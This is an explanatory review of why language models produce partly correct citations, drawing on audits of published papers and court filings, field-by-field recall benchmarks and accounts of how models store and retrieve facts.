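# Near-miss recall: why language models get parts of a fact right and swap the rest

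## What a near miss is and how a language model produces a multi-part fact

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They often state a fact with some parts right and others wrong. A generated biography may pair the right profession with the wrong university, and a generated reference may credit a real researcher with a paper that somebody else wrote. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, the general term for false output that reads as if it were true. Partly correct answers are worth treating separately because the correct parts make the wrong ones harder to notice, and because which parts are right and which are wrong is a clue to how a model stores and retrieves facts.

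*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a citation for a paper that does not exist, although several parts of the citation are real. The title was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", where CLV stands for customer lifetime value. The model listed the authors as Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, and the source as the Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice, 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10.

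| Piece of the invented reference | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Chitturi, P. and Raghunathan, B. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, two authors of a 2007 paper on product design. The surnames are real and both initials are wrong. |
| Sciandra, R. and Sikora, J. | Niimi names no source. |
| "RFM and CLV: Using" | The opening of a 2005 article by Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee, which continues "iso-value curves for customer base analysis". |
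| "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | Invented. |
| The journal | Real. Richard Webber published an article there in 2013. |
| 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10 | Invented, according to Niimi. |

The numbers match real pages in the journal. The publisher's page for the Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice (2010) dates issue 2 of volume 12 to October 2010, so the first pages of issue 1 existed in the year the model gave. However, no paper with that title and those authors appears on them.

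A reference is a composite fact, meaning that it has several parts that must all belong to the same thing. Each part is called a component, or a field when the fact is a reference. The full set of correct components for one real thing is its record. A near miss is an output in which some components match a real record and at least one does not. The customer-analysis reference is a loose near miss because it combines parts of three records and doesn't closely match any of them. GPT-4.1 produced a closer one for a well-known paper on retrieval-augmented generation, a method that lets a model consult documents. It got the title and first author right but gave the wrong venue and the year 2023 instead of 2020.

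The looser kind of near miss is hard to score because counting right and wrong components requires a target record, and an open request for "recent papers" doesn't specify one. The journal in the invented reference is correct if the target is Webber's article but wrong if it is the article by Fader and colleagues.

### Labels for the parts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, specified the target paper by putting its title and first author in the prompt, and asked for the full reference. They labelled each field separately. Simple matching rules identified the correct and missing fields. For most of the rest, a language model judged whether the value overlapped meaningfully with the true one and, if not, whether it clearly came from a different paper. The same labels can be applied to other facts with several parts.

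| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The value matches the record, apart from formatting | "Julian McAuley" for Julian J. McAuley |
| Missing | The record has the component and the output omits it | No DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) for a paper that has one |
| Partly correct | The value overlaps with the true one | "Vaswani, A. et al." where the record names every author |
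| Substituted | The wrong value truly belongs to a different record | "ICML 2020" for a paper from another conference, NeurIPS 2017 |
| Fabricated | The wrong value belongs to no known record | The DOI "10.1234/fake.5678" |

The distinction between a substitution and a fabrication is only as reliable as the search for the wrong value's source. Asked to cite a paper on relapse after surgery for a urinary-tract cancer, GPT-5 returned a different real paper by the same first author, from the same year and on the same disease. The judge labelled the title, journal and DOI substituted but the volume, issue and pages fabricated, although Rao and Callison-Burch note that those numbers fit the substituted journal. In another case, Gemini 3 Flash gave pages 539–547 for a conference paper that occupies pages 548–556, and the judge called this a fabrication. A nine-page paper immediately before the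 correct one would occupy those pages, so the range may belong to a record that nobody looked up.

The judge was told to choose "substituted" only on clear evidence, so it tended to label doubtful cases "fabricated". When a person relabelled a sample, 16 of the 158 fields that the judge had labelled "fabricated" turned out to be substitutions. This kind of scoring therefore probably undercounts substitutions somewhat.

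### Writing a record one token at a time

A model does not fetch a finished reference and print it. It writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from left to right. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the text on which the next step depends. *MM-Snowball* (2026), a study of errors in conversations about images, states the rule in its standard form: the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and all the tokens before it. Grouping the tokens by component gives the same rule for a record. With three fields it reads:

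P(record | prompt) = P(author | prompt) × P(journal | prompt, author) × P(year | prompt, author, journal)

Suppose a user wants the 2005 article by Fader and colleagues in the Journal of Marketing Research, and the only article the model might confuse it with is Webber's from 2013. To use made-up numbers, the model writes "Fader" with probability 0.7 and "Webber" with probability 0.3. After writing "Fader", it gets the journal right with probability 0.8, and if the journal is right, it gets the year right with probability 0.9. The probability that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50, even though each step had at least a 0.7 probability of being right.

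If the model starts with the wrong name, "Webber", it is much less likely to get the journal and then the year right. The probability of the right journal drops to 0.1, because Webber's name goes with another journal. Suppose the right year has a probability of 0.4 after the right journal and 0.02 after a wrong one. The year is then right with probability 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 6%. After "Fader", if the right year still has a probability of 0.5 after a wrong journal, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%.

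The dependence also helps a reader who checks only part of the answer. In this example, the model gets the author right 70% of the time. If the reader checks the journal and it is correct, the chance that the author is correct rises to 95%. If the journal is wrong, the chance falls to 34%. If the fields were independent, checking one would not change the chance that the others are correct.

In one record from Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 placed "Switch Transformers" in volume 36 of NeurIPS, in 2023. The paper appeared in volume 23 of the Journal of Machine Learning Research, in 2022. Other references in the sample put NeurIPS volume 33 in 2020 and volume 34 in 2021, so the model gave the wrong volume for the paper but the right one for the conference and year it had already written.

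The product rule, however, holds for any process that writes in sequence, so it cannot show whether the early error caused the later one or whether the same gap in the model's knowledge caused both. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When the researchers tested the models on those mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The wrong answer the model had already given therefore explains most of these mistakes better than ignorance does.

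Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The effect remained when Chakrabarti kept only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which is evidence that hard topics are not the whole cause. Despite its higher ratio, the larger model had a lower error rate after an unsupported claim, roughly 50% against 80% for the smallest. These rates come from multiplying each ratio by the model's error rate after a supported claim, which was 29% for the larger model and 74% for the smallest.

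Chakrabarti also tested an intervention that ran a stronger model alongside the original. Between an unsupported claim and the next claim, it damped the tokens on which the two models' disagreement was unusually far from its average, while leaving the average unchanged. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the follow-on errors, depending on the model. That is decent evidence for a causal chain, but the stronger model helps to pick the tokens, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge. Both studies concern claims in prose, and the effect could well be larger or smaller when an error in one field of a reference leads to an error in another.

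### Where the parts come from inside the model

A model writes using its weights and the text in front of it. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The text is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its weights alone, without search or documents. Niimi's request contained no volume number, so the "12" had to come from parametric memory. A search tool adds retrieved pages to the prompt, where the model can copy from them. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with web search switched on, but they could not determine through the commercial interfaces whether a field came from a retrieved page or from memory.

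Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how a model turns these sources into a next token. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The running total for one token is its residual stream. Layers come in two types. Attention layers carry information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to the current one, so that "bank" after "mud" and "fish" comes to mean a riverbank. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one token's stream at a time, and researchers attribute much of the recall of stored facts to them. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

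*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a simplified account of how a language model processes the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". Attention first carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names into a representation of the person and adds information that its weights associate with him, including basketball. Attention then carries that information to the position of "plays", where it raises the score of "basketball". The association is stored in the weights even when a prompt doesn't mention Jordan, and if training has stored a false association, the model retrieves it in the same way.

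A reference needs several such lookups, one each for the journal, volume and first page. On this account, they could draw on different records. Whatever ties an attribute to the right entity, rather than to a similar one, is called binding.

Models seem to represent each entity or property as a direction in the space of these vectors, and to fit in more directions than a layer has neurons. The directions must then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Beckmann and Queloz treat it as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn. If the hypothesis is right, this overlap is one physical form of interference, in which stored facts disturb one another.

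### Four explanations for a wrong part

The simplest explanation is that the model never stored the component. The training text may have lacked it, or mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn it. Then rewording the question or giving the model more time to reason should not help it produce the right component, except by luck or by inference from other facts.

The model may instead have stored the component but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes this case from the previous one. The test took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. A fact counted as stored if the model supplied the answer in more than half of its gradable attempts, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed after it. A fact counted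 as known if the model could answer four ordinary questions about it without the passage, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored with one success out of two but as known only with four out of four. Wikipedia facts are also a favourable case, and a model may never have stored the page range of a little-cited marketing article.

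A model may also retrieve a component correctly but from the wrong record. If so, the wrong value should belong to another real thing, usually one that resembles the target, and if several values are wrong, they should agree with one another. GPT-5's answer about the cancer paper fits this pattern closely.

Or the model may have guessed from a general pattern. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned only how common each birthplace or employer was across the population. After a while, they began to connect particular values with particular people. A model at the earlier stage can complete a biography plausibly without any information about its subject. Such guesses should be typical values for the field and should not tend to match one particular record.

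The labels alone don't show which of these explanations is correct. Rao and Callison-Burch read a fabricated value as a sign of generation from noise and a substituted value as a sign that the model retrieved the wrong record. That is reasonable for a title or a DOI, because those values are unique. But thousands of real papers date from 2010, so a wrong "2010" might be a guess or might come from any one of them. The judge in their study never labelled a year or an issue number as substituted. The explanations can also combine within a single field. In "Chitturi, P.", the surname matches one real marketing researcher, but the source of the initial is unclear.

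## Audits of published papers and court filings

False references have appeared in published papers and court filings, and since late 2025 several groups have tried to count them. They look up references in databases of real publications and treat any without a match as suspect. Their rules for a match differ, so one group may count a near miss that another leaves out.

### Searching for titles that do not exist

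In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues compared the title of each reference with two large catalogues. They accepted a title if it was within three character edits of a catalogued one, if one of the two titles began or ended with the other, or if the two differed by at most a tenth of their combined length. A language model then removed news articles, software and other non-academic sources, and re-extracted badly parsed titles for a second search. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar.

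Some genuine references fail every one of these searches, so the researchers estimated the overall rate of hallucination instead of labelling individual references. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and attributed the increase to language models. By August 2025 the increase amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Students then looked up 100 unmatched references from each collection by hand, and their results broadly agreed with the estimates.

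Extending the trend through the last four months of 2025 gives a projected total of 146,932 hallucinated references for the year. Almost two-thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers appear to have scaled up from their 10% sample.

This method doesn't detect a near miss if the title is right, even if every author is wrong. It does detect the opposite kind, in which a real researcher gets credit for a paper that doesn't exist. On arXiv, names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match a researcher working on a similar topic. The researchers who did match had 68.8% more publications than those in comparable real references, so many of the invented titles came with real and prominent names.

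The widely reported figure of one paper in 277 comes from *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026). They scanned 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed, a biomedical index, gives each article. Their program fetched the record with that number and flagged any reference that didn't match it. A language model set aside informally shortened titles, and the program searched four databases for the rest. They classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases, and only as a reference error if it existed under another identifier.

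The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated that 91% of the references the program called fabricated really were. They did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

The *Lancet* audit probably missed many invented references. Its rate for the last quarter of 2025 works out at about 0.013% of the checked references, roughly a twentieth of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive in August. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried a wrong identifier. Topaz and colleagues excluded 28.5 million references without identifiers. They describe these as mostly websites, books and other unindexed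 material, but they would also include completely invented papers. Zhao and colleagues may also have overestimated the rate if the catalogues they used were slow to add recent papers, which would explain part of the gap.

Smaller audits rely more on checking by hand. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, *Nature*, 2026) describes a check of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The company Grounded AI ranked them by risk, and *Nature*'s news team looked up references in the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 were unclear.

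Two audits of computer science conferences began by checking the titles of cited works. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations among almost 18,000 from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. *GhostCite* (2026) covers 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. Its title check flagged 2,530 citations as potentially problematic but did not confirm that they were fabricated.

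### What moderation and peer review remove

Moderators at arXiv do not systematically check reference lists, but they reject some papers for other faults. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the rate of hallucinated references reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references still got through moderation. They also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in them.

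The second figure covers only papers that a journal accepted. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in publications. Both observations could be right if journals mostly reject papers with false references and seldom correct the references in papers they accept. Publishers also rarely make corrections after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit.

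### Types of false reference at NeurIPS 2025

The most detailed evidence on individual citation fields comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with a tool sold by their company, GPTZero. The tool flagged references that it could not find online, and staff checked those by hand. The report lists 100 false references from 53 papers, with a note on each reference.

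Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most conspicuous fault.

| Ansari's type | Share | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | No overlap with any real work |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | A mixture of real and false components |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A working identifier that leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2% | Unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" |
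| Semantic hallucination | 1% | A plausible title that no real paper has |

Ansari concludes that models usually invent references outright rather than corrupt real ones, classing 66 of the 100 references as total fabrications and the other 34 as something less. But GPTZero noted a real title, a similar title or a real author in the field for about 40 of the 100, so some of the 66 must at least loosely resemble real work.

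One of the 66 was a near miss. The reference credited Mehdi Azabou and others with "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", dated 2022. GPTZero found no matching author or title. The researchers who cited it in their NeurIPS paper then explained that they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 paper whose first author is Azabou. The reference therefore had the correct first author, and its title began with the same four letters. Without the explanation, nobody would have known which paper to compare it with.

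Ansari also reports that all 100 references failed in more than one way, which is too strong. The coding procedure guaranteed this result, because Ansari, the only coder, gave every reference both a primary and a secondary fault. In GPTZero's notes, three references have errors only in the author list, though most of the others have several wrong fields.

### Three near misses, field by field

A NeurIPS paper on privacy cites MuSR, a test of reasoning in language models. The citation has the right title and mostly the right authors.

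| Field | In the NeurIPS paper | In the real record | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" | The same | Correct |
| Authors | Sprague, Ye, Richardson, Durrett | Sprague, Ye, Durrett and two others | Partly correct |
| Venue | EMNLP | ICLR | Substituted |
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | Wrong, source unclear |

Both venues are real conferences that could publish such a paper. The year might have come with the wrong conference or from a preprint, since researchers often post a paper online the year before a conference publishes it.

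Another reference gives the title of DeepFM, a paper on predicting which advertisements people click, but lists the authors as Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, the venue as ICLR and the year as 2015. All three details belong to one other paper, which introduced the Adam training method. That fits retrieval from the wrong record, but a person could make the same error by pasting half of one bibliography entry over another.

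A third reference has the right title, conference and year for a 2023 paper on speculative decoding, a way to make language models write faster. But it lists the authors as "Yair Leviathan, Clemens Rosenbaum, and Slav Petrov". The real first author is Yaniv Leviathan, and the other two names are wrong. The model may have learned the name as "Y. Leviathan" and expanded the initial incorrectly. Shmatko and colleagues list this kind of expansion among the errors common in model output and rare in human writing.

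All three titles are real, so the title search by Zhao and colleagues would have accepted these references as genuine.

### Court filings

A legal citation is also a composite fact, made up of the parties, the court, the year, and the volume and page where the decision appears. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

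The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology vendor. The database counts cases, so a filing with twenty invented precedents adds only one. We can't calculate a rate from these counts because nobody knows how many filings contain citations written by a model.

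In an analysis on Social Science Space of court incidents up to mid-December 2025, fabricated citations were the most frequent type, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. The ranking doesn't give the ratio of invented cases to misdescribed real ones, and neither category corresponds exactly to near misses. A filing that misrepresents a precedent may give the right name, court, volume and page and get only the decision wrong. But a real case name with the wrong volume number could be counted as a fabrication, because a judge who looks up the citation finds a different case. Tests that ask models about known cases can separate these errors.

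Judges also have more reason to comment on a case that doesn't exist than on a wrong page number, so the database probably underrepresents near misses relative to complete fabrications.

### How the evidence distorts the mix of errors

A document rarely shows which model wrote a reference, what the prompt was or whether the model could search. The user may have supplied the title of a near miss, and the model only the other fields. Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that such tools almost never invent references but can pass on small errors from the index they search. A wrong year passed on this way would be a near miss unrelated to parametric memory. When the tools are unknown, audits may therefore overstate how many near misses come from memory.

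Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the wrong journal, *Nature*, and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference. That statement identifies the tool, but not the prompt or whether ChatGPT had searched the web.

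Guesses about the origin of an error can easily be wrong. Ansari found one of the NeurIPS references, to a supposed paper called "Neuralrgb-d", in an earlier preprint and suggested that a model had learned it from there. But the preprint looks like an earlier draft of the NeurIPS paper, since both are called "NFL-BA" and concern near-field light bundle adjustment. If so, its authors probably just kept the reference from their draft.

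People also make citation errors. Naddaf and Quill say the usual ones before language models included misspelled author names and wrong years, journal titles or DOIs. The closest these audits come to a pre-2023 rate is the share of references that Zhao and colleagues could not match before ChatGPT. They plot this share without giving a figure, but the scale of the plot and the later rise suggest roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of references on arXiv. If so, between a third and a half of the unmatched arXiv references in August 2025 would have been unmatched anyway. This baseline includes both human mistakes and matching failures, but it leaves out wrong years and missing co-authors because the test uses only titles.

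Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026), in *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, found only eight fabricated references among 127,063 in papers from 2023, when ChatGPT was already available. Ordinary human errors therefore look much more like near misses than total inventions. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, classed most suspicious references as mismatched metadata, valid variants or ordinary irregularities, and only 30, in 14 papers, as hallucinated.

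An audit that counted every wrong field would attribute many human near misses to models. GPTZero's rule excludes misspellings, missing page numbers and other plausibly human errors, so it leaves out some near misses that models produce.

These counts exclude errors that authors or editors corrected before publication. An author who searches for an invented title finds nothing and will probably delete the reference. If the title is right but the year or a co-author is wrong, the search finds the real paper and the error is easier to overlook. Checking should therefore raise the proportion of near misses among the errors in published papers, but an audit based on titles will undercount them.

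In a made-up example, models write 100 total inventions and 100 near misses. Authors remove 80 of the inventions but only 40 of the near misses, which leaves 20 and 60. An audit that checks only titles then finds all 20 inventions but only the 15 near misses with wrong titles. Total inventions make up 50% of the errors the models wrote and 25% of those in print, but 57% of those the audit reports.

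## Recall tests scored field by field

Recall tests avoid the blind spots of audits because researchers write the prompt themselves, decide whether the model can search, and check every reference it returns. If they score each field separately, they can also see which fields the model tends to get wrong together.

### Nine open models without search

In 2026, researchers ran such a test on nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each of 50 computer science topics, they asked every model for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references in each of eight citation styles. The models had no search tool, so the references came from parametric memory. The test produced 108,000 references, or 12,000 per model, and an automatic verifier checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI of each.

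Every model got author names wrong far more often than the other fields. The table gives accuracies for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B when it wrote five references at a time. The last column covers about 100 references on ten of the topics, which the researchers used as the baseline for a later experiment.

| Field | All 50 topics | Sample of ten topics |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 45.8% | 76.3% |
| Authors | 16.0% | 17.5% |
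| Year | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| Venue | 39.8% | 41.2% |
| DOI | 54.9% | 54.6% |

The researchers attribute the differences between the columns to the choice of topics. Qwen's title accuracy ranged from nearly 0% on some topics to over 90% on others. In the ten-topic sample, title accuracy was much higher than average, but author-list accuracy hardly improved. A model that can recall the titles of a field's papers doesn't necessarily seem able to recall the author names too, although 100 references is a small sample.

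The DOI figure looks too high. For DOIs to be right more often than titles, at least 9% of the references must have had a correct DOI and an incorrect title. That would be odd, because a DOI, unlike a title, is a nearly arbitrary string. The verifier may have been strict about the wording of titles, or it may have accepted some DOIs that led to a different paper.

The first two references in a list had notably fewer errors than the later ones, and the error rate was roughly flat from the third onwards. The researchers suggest that models start with the references they remember most reliably. If so, a longer list will be less accurate on average, even if asking for more does no harm in itself, because the first two references make up 40% of a list of five but only 13% of a list of fifteen. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference between short and long lists was small.

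Other tests don't show a consistent effect of length either. In *GhostCite*'s test of 13 models and 375,440 references, between 14% and 95% of the references were hallucinated, depending on the model, with no consistent relation to the number requested at once. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compared a request for five references with a request for a short literature survey citing eight. The share they could match to a real paper rose from 38% to 48% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9% to 2% for Qwen 2.5-14B. Length wasn't the only change, because the survey prompt also asked for several categories of approach. Still, the results are what one would expect if Sonnet could recall more real papers than fit in a list of five and Qwen could not.

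Citation style had no statistically significant effect on any field, and the largest gap between any two of the eight styles was under four percentage points. This may not be evidence against the idea that an early error leads to later ones. Citation styles put the fields in different orders, but the models returned their references in JSON, a format with named fields, so they may have written the fields in the same order whatever style the prompt named.

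### Reasoning and recall

Some of the nine models had gone through reasoning distillation, which is further training on worked solutions from a stronger model. These models recalled references less well. The training may have disturbed facts they had stored earlier, though the comparison alone isn't enough to establish this.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't change its weights. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the details and abstracts of 1,000 published papers. They asked it for 20 relevant references for each paper, once at low and once at high reasoning effort, without search. A reference counted as verified if a database held a paper with nearly the same title, the same surname for the first author and a roughly similar author list. The verified share rose from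 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort.

The share of references with correct metadata, which also had to have the right year and no conflicting identifier, rose from 61.5% to 71.7%. By subtraction, at least 17% of the low-effort references and 13% of the high-effort ones named a real paper but had an error in the year or identifier. More reasoning therefore reduced both invented references and near misses.

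This could mean that reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts, which would fit the earlier finding by Calderon and colleagues that models often fail to recall such facts without it. But only about 37% of the low-effort references reappeared in the high-effort lists, and Mobini and colleagues point out that the model may have shifted towards papers that are better known or better indexed. To test retrieval, researchers would have to request the same papers at both settings.

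### Whether the fields fail together

If the five fields in the nine-model test failed independently, the chance of getting them all right would be the product of their accuracies. For Qwen2.5-32B on all 50 topics, that is:

0.160 × 0.458 × 0.430 × 0.398 × 0.549 ≈ 0.007

If the fields were independent, about 0.7% of references would be fully right. If every reference with the right authors were also right in its other fields, the share would reach its maximum of 16.0%, the accuracy of the weakest field.

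The total accuracy in the test was 10.5%. The five fields average 39.9%, so the total probably counts only references with every field right. If so, fully correct references were about 15 times as common as they would be if the fields were independent, and when the author field was right, the other four were all right about 66% of the time, compared with 4% under independence.

Something must link the fields, and the simplest candidate is whether the model knows the paper at all. Suppose, for illustration, that Qwen knows 10.4% of its references completely, and that in the rest each field is right or wrong independently, at whatever rates reproduce the accuracies in the table. Then 10.5% of references would be fully correct, which matches the observed share.

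So the total is good evidence that the model knows some references as wholes, but hardly any evidence that the errors within a near miss share a cause. The researchers also trained classifiers to detect errors in one field from Qwen's internal activations, and these did little better than chance on the other fields. The scoring may add to the link, because a verifier that can't find the cited paper has no record to check the authors or the year against.

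### When the cited paper is real

Setting aside completely invented references helps in studying near misses. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide data that make this possible in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models without search to supply it, including a PubMed number or DOI. The models date from March 2023 to May 2026.

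In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that had appeared in print, so there was no true answer. The researchers therefore looked up whatever title the model gave and compared the other fields with that paper's record. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% had a title that matched no indexed paper and 1.7% were refusals. The remaining 42.9% named a real paper, and the researchers divided these by whether at least one identifier led to it.

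| Field | Identifier leads to the paper (7,581 references) | No identifier leads to the paper (2,948 references) |
|---|---|---|
| Journal correct | 97.1% | 67.7% |
| Year correct | 95.8% | 65.0% |

A working identifier is thus strong evidence that the journal and year are right too, but much weaker evidence that the author list is. Among references with a working identifier that named individual authors, only 51.7% had the right author list. Every field was right in 48.3% of all references with a working identifier, and in at least 86% of the rest, only the author list was wrong.

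If the journal, year and authors were each right or wrong independently, 47.4% of answers in this group would be fully right. The maximum possible is 51.0%, the share with the right authors. The observed 48.3% is close to the prediction, but this is a weak test because the journal and year were so rarely wrong. The result fits the idea that most of the link between fields comes from whether the model knows the paper.

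The author field is also harder than the others because it combines several facts. If a model got each name right 90% of the time, independently, it would get a list of eight names right only 43% of the time. The actual errors were less evenly spread, with models typically giving the right first author and inventing the rest. Papers often shorten author lists to the first author and "et al.", so co-authors probably appear less often in training text.

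Models that are about equally good at naming a real paper can differ widely in how well they list its authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. As a result, 54.6% of Opus's responses were fully correct, the best result of any model, compared with 19.9% of Sonnet's.

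GPT-5.5 came second with 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the test, declined to answer 52.1% of the time, saying it couldn't supply reliable details. When it did answer, it invented the paper 21.3% of the time. Among the five models from 2026, 31.8% of responses were fully correct, about twice the figure for all 26 models.

The label "substituted" can also mislead for identifiers. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue around the heart with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so a number made up at random will often belong to some paper. The two papers' subjects are unrelated, so the model more likely made up the number than took it from a similar record.

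### A benchmark with web search

Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, each write a BibTeX entry (a reference with named fields) for 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models got 83.6% of the applicable fields right, but only 50.9% of the 2,793 entries were correct in every field.

The errors cluster here too. An average entry had about eight applicable fields, so if errors were independent, only about a fifth of the entries would have been fully correct. The researchers also calculated how often one field was wrong when another was wrong.

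| Field that is wrong | Other field | Chance that the other is wrong too | Error rate of the other field overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Title | 71% | 19.4% |
| Author | Year | 74% | 11.7% |
| Author | Venue | 77% | 12.4% |
| Year | Venue | 87% | 12.4% |
| Year | DOI | 91% | 24.5% |
| Venue | DOI | 98% | 24.5% |
| Title | Author | 33% | 8.9% |

Rao and Callison-Burch infer two kinds of failure. In wholesale substitution, the model returns the record of a different paper, so the author, year, venue and DOI are all wrong. In an isolated error, it recalls the right paper but gets one detail wrong. They see evidence for this in the fact that a wrong author usually comes with a wrong title, but a wrong title usually comes with the right author.

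The asymmetry follows from the difference in error rates. The title was wrong about twice as often as the author, and both were wrong in about 6.3% of entries, which is 71% of the author errors and 33% of the title errors. Any two fields with these error rates and this overlap would give the same percentages, whatever caused the errors.

Their own counts also show that wholesale substitution, defined as at least three fields labeled "substituted", was rare. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and another 463 had three or more wrong fields but fewer than three substitutions. Only 14, or 1%, met the definition. Those 14 can't account for the roughly 250 entries with the wrong author, about 180 of which also had the wrong year.

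The judge used the label "substituted" sparingly, for only about 230 of the roughly 3,800 errors in the benchmark, so the definition misses some cases.

### Blank fields and joint errors

Most of the errors were omissions. About 10% of all applicable fields were missing, compared with 3.5% that were partly correct, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% substituted. For DOIs, omissions made up about two-thirds of the errors.

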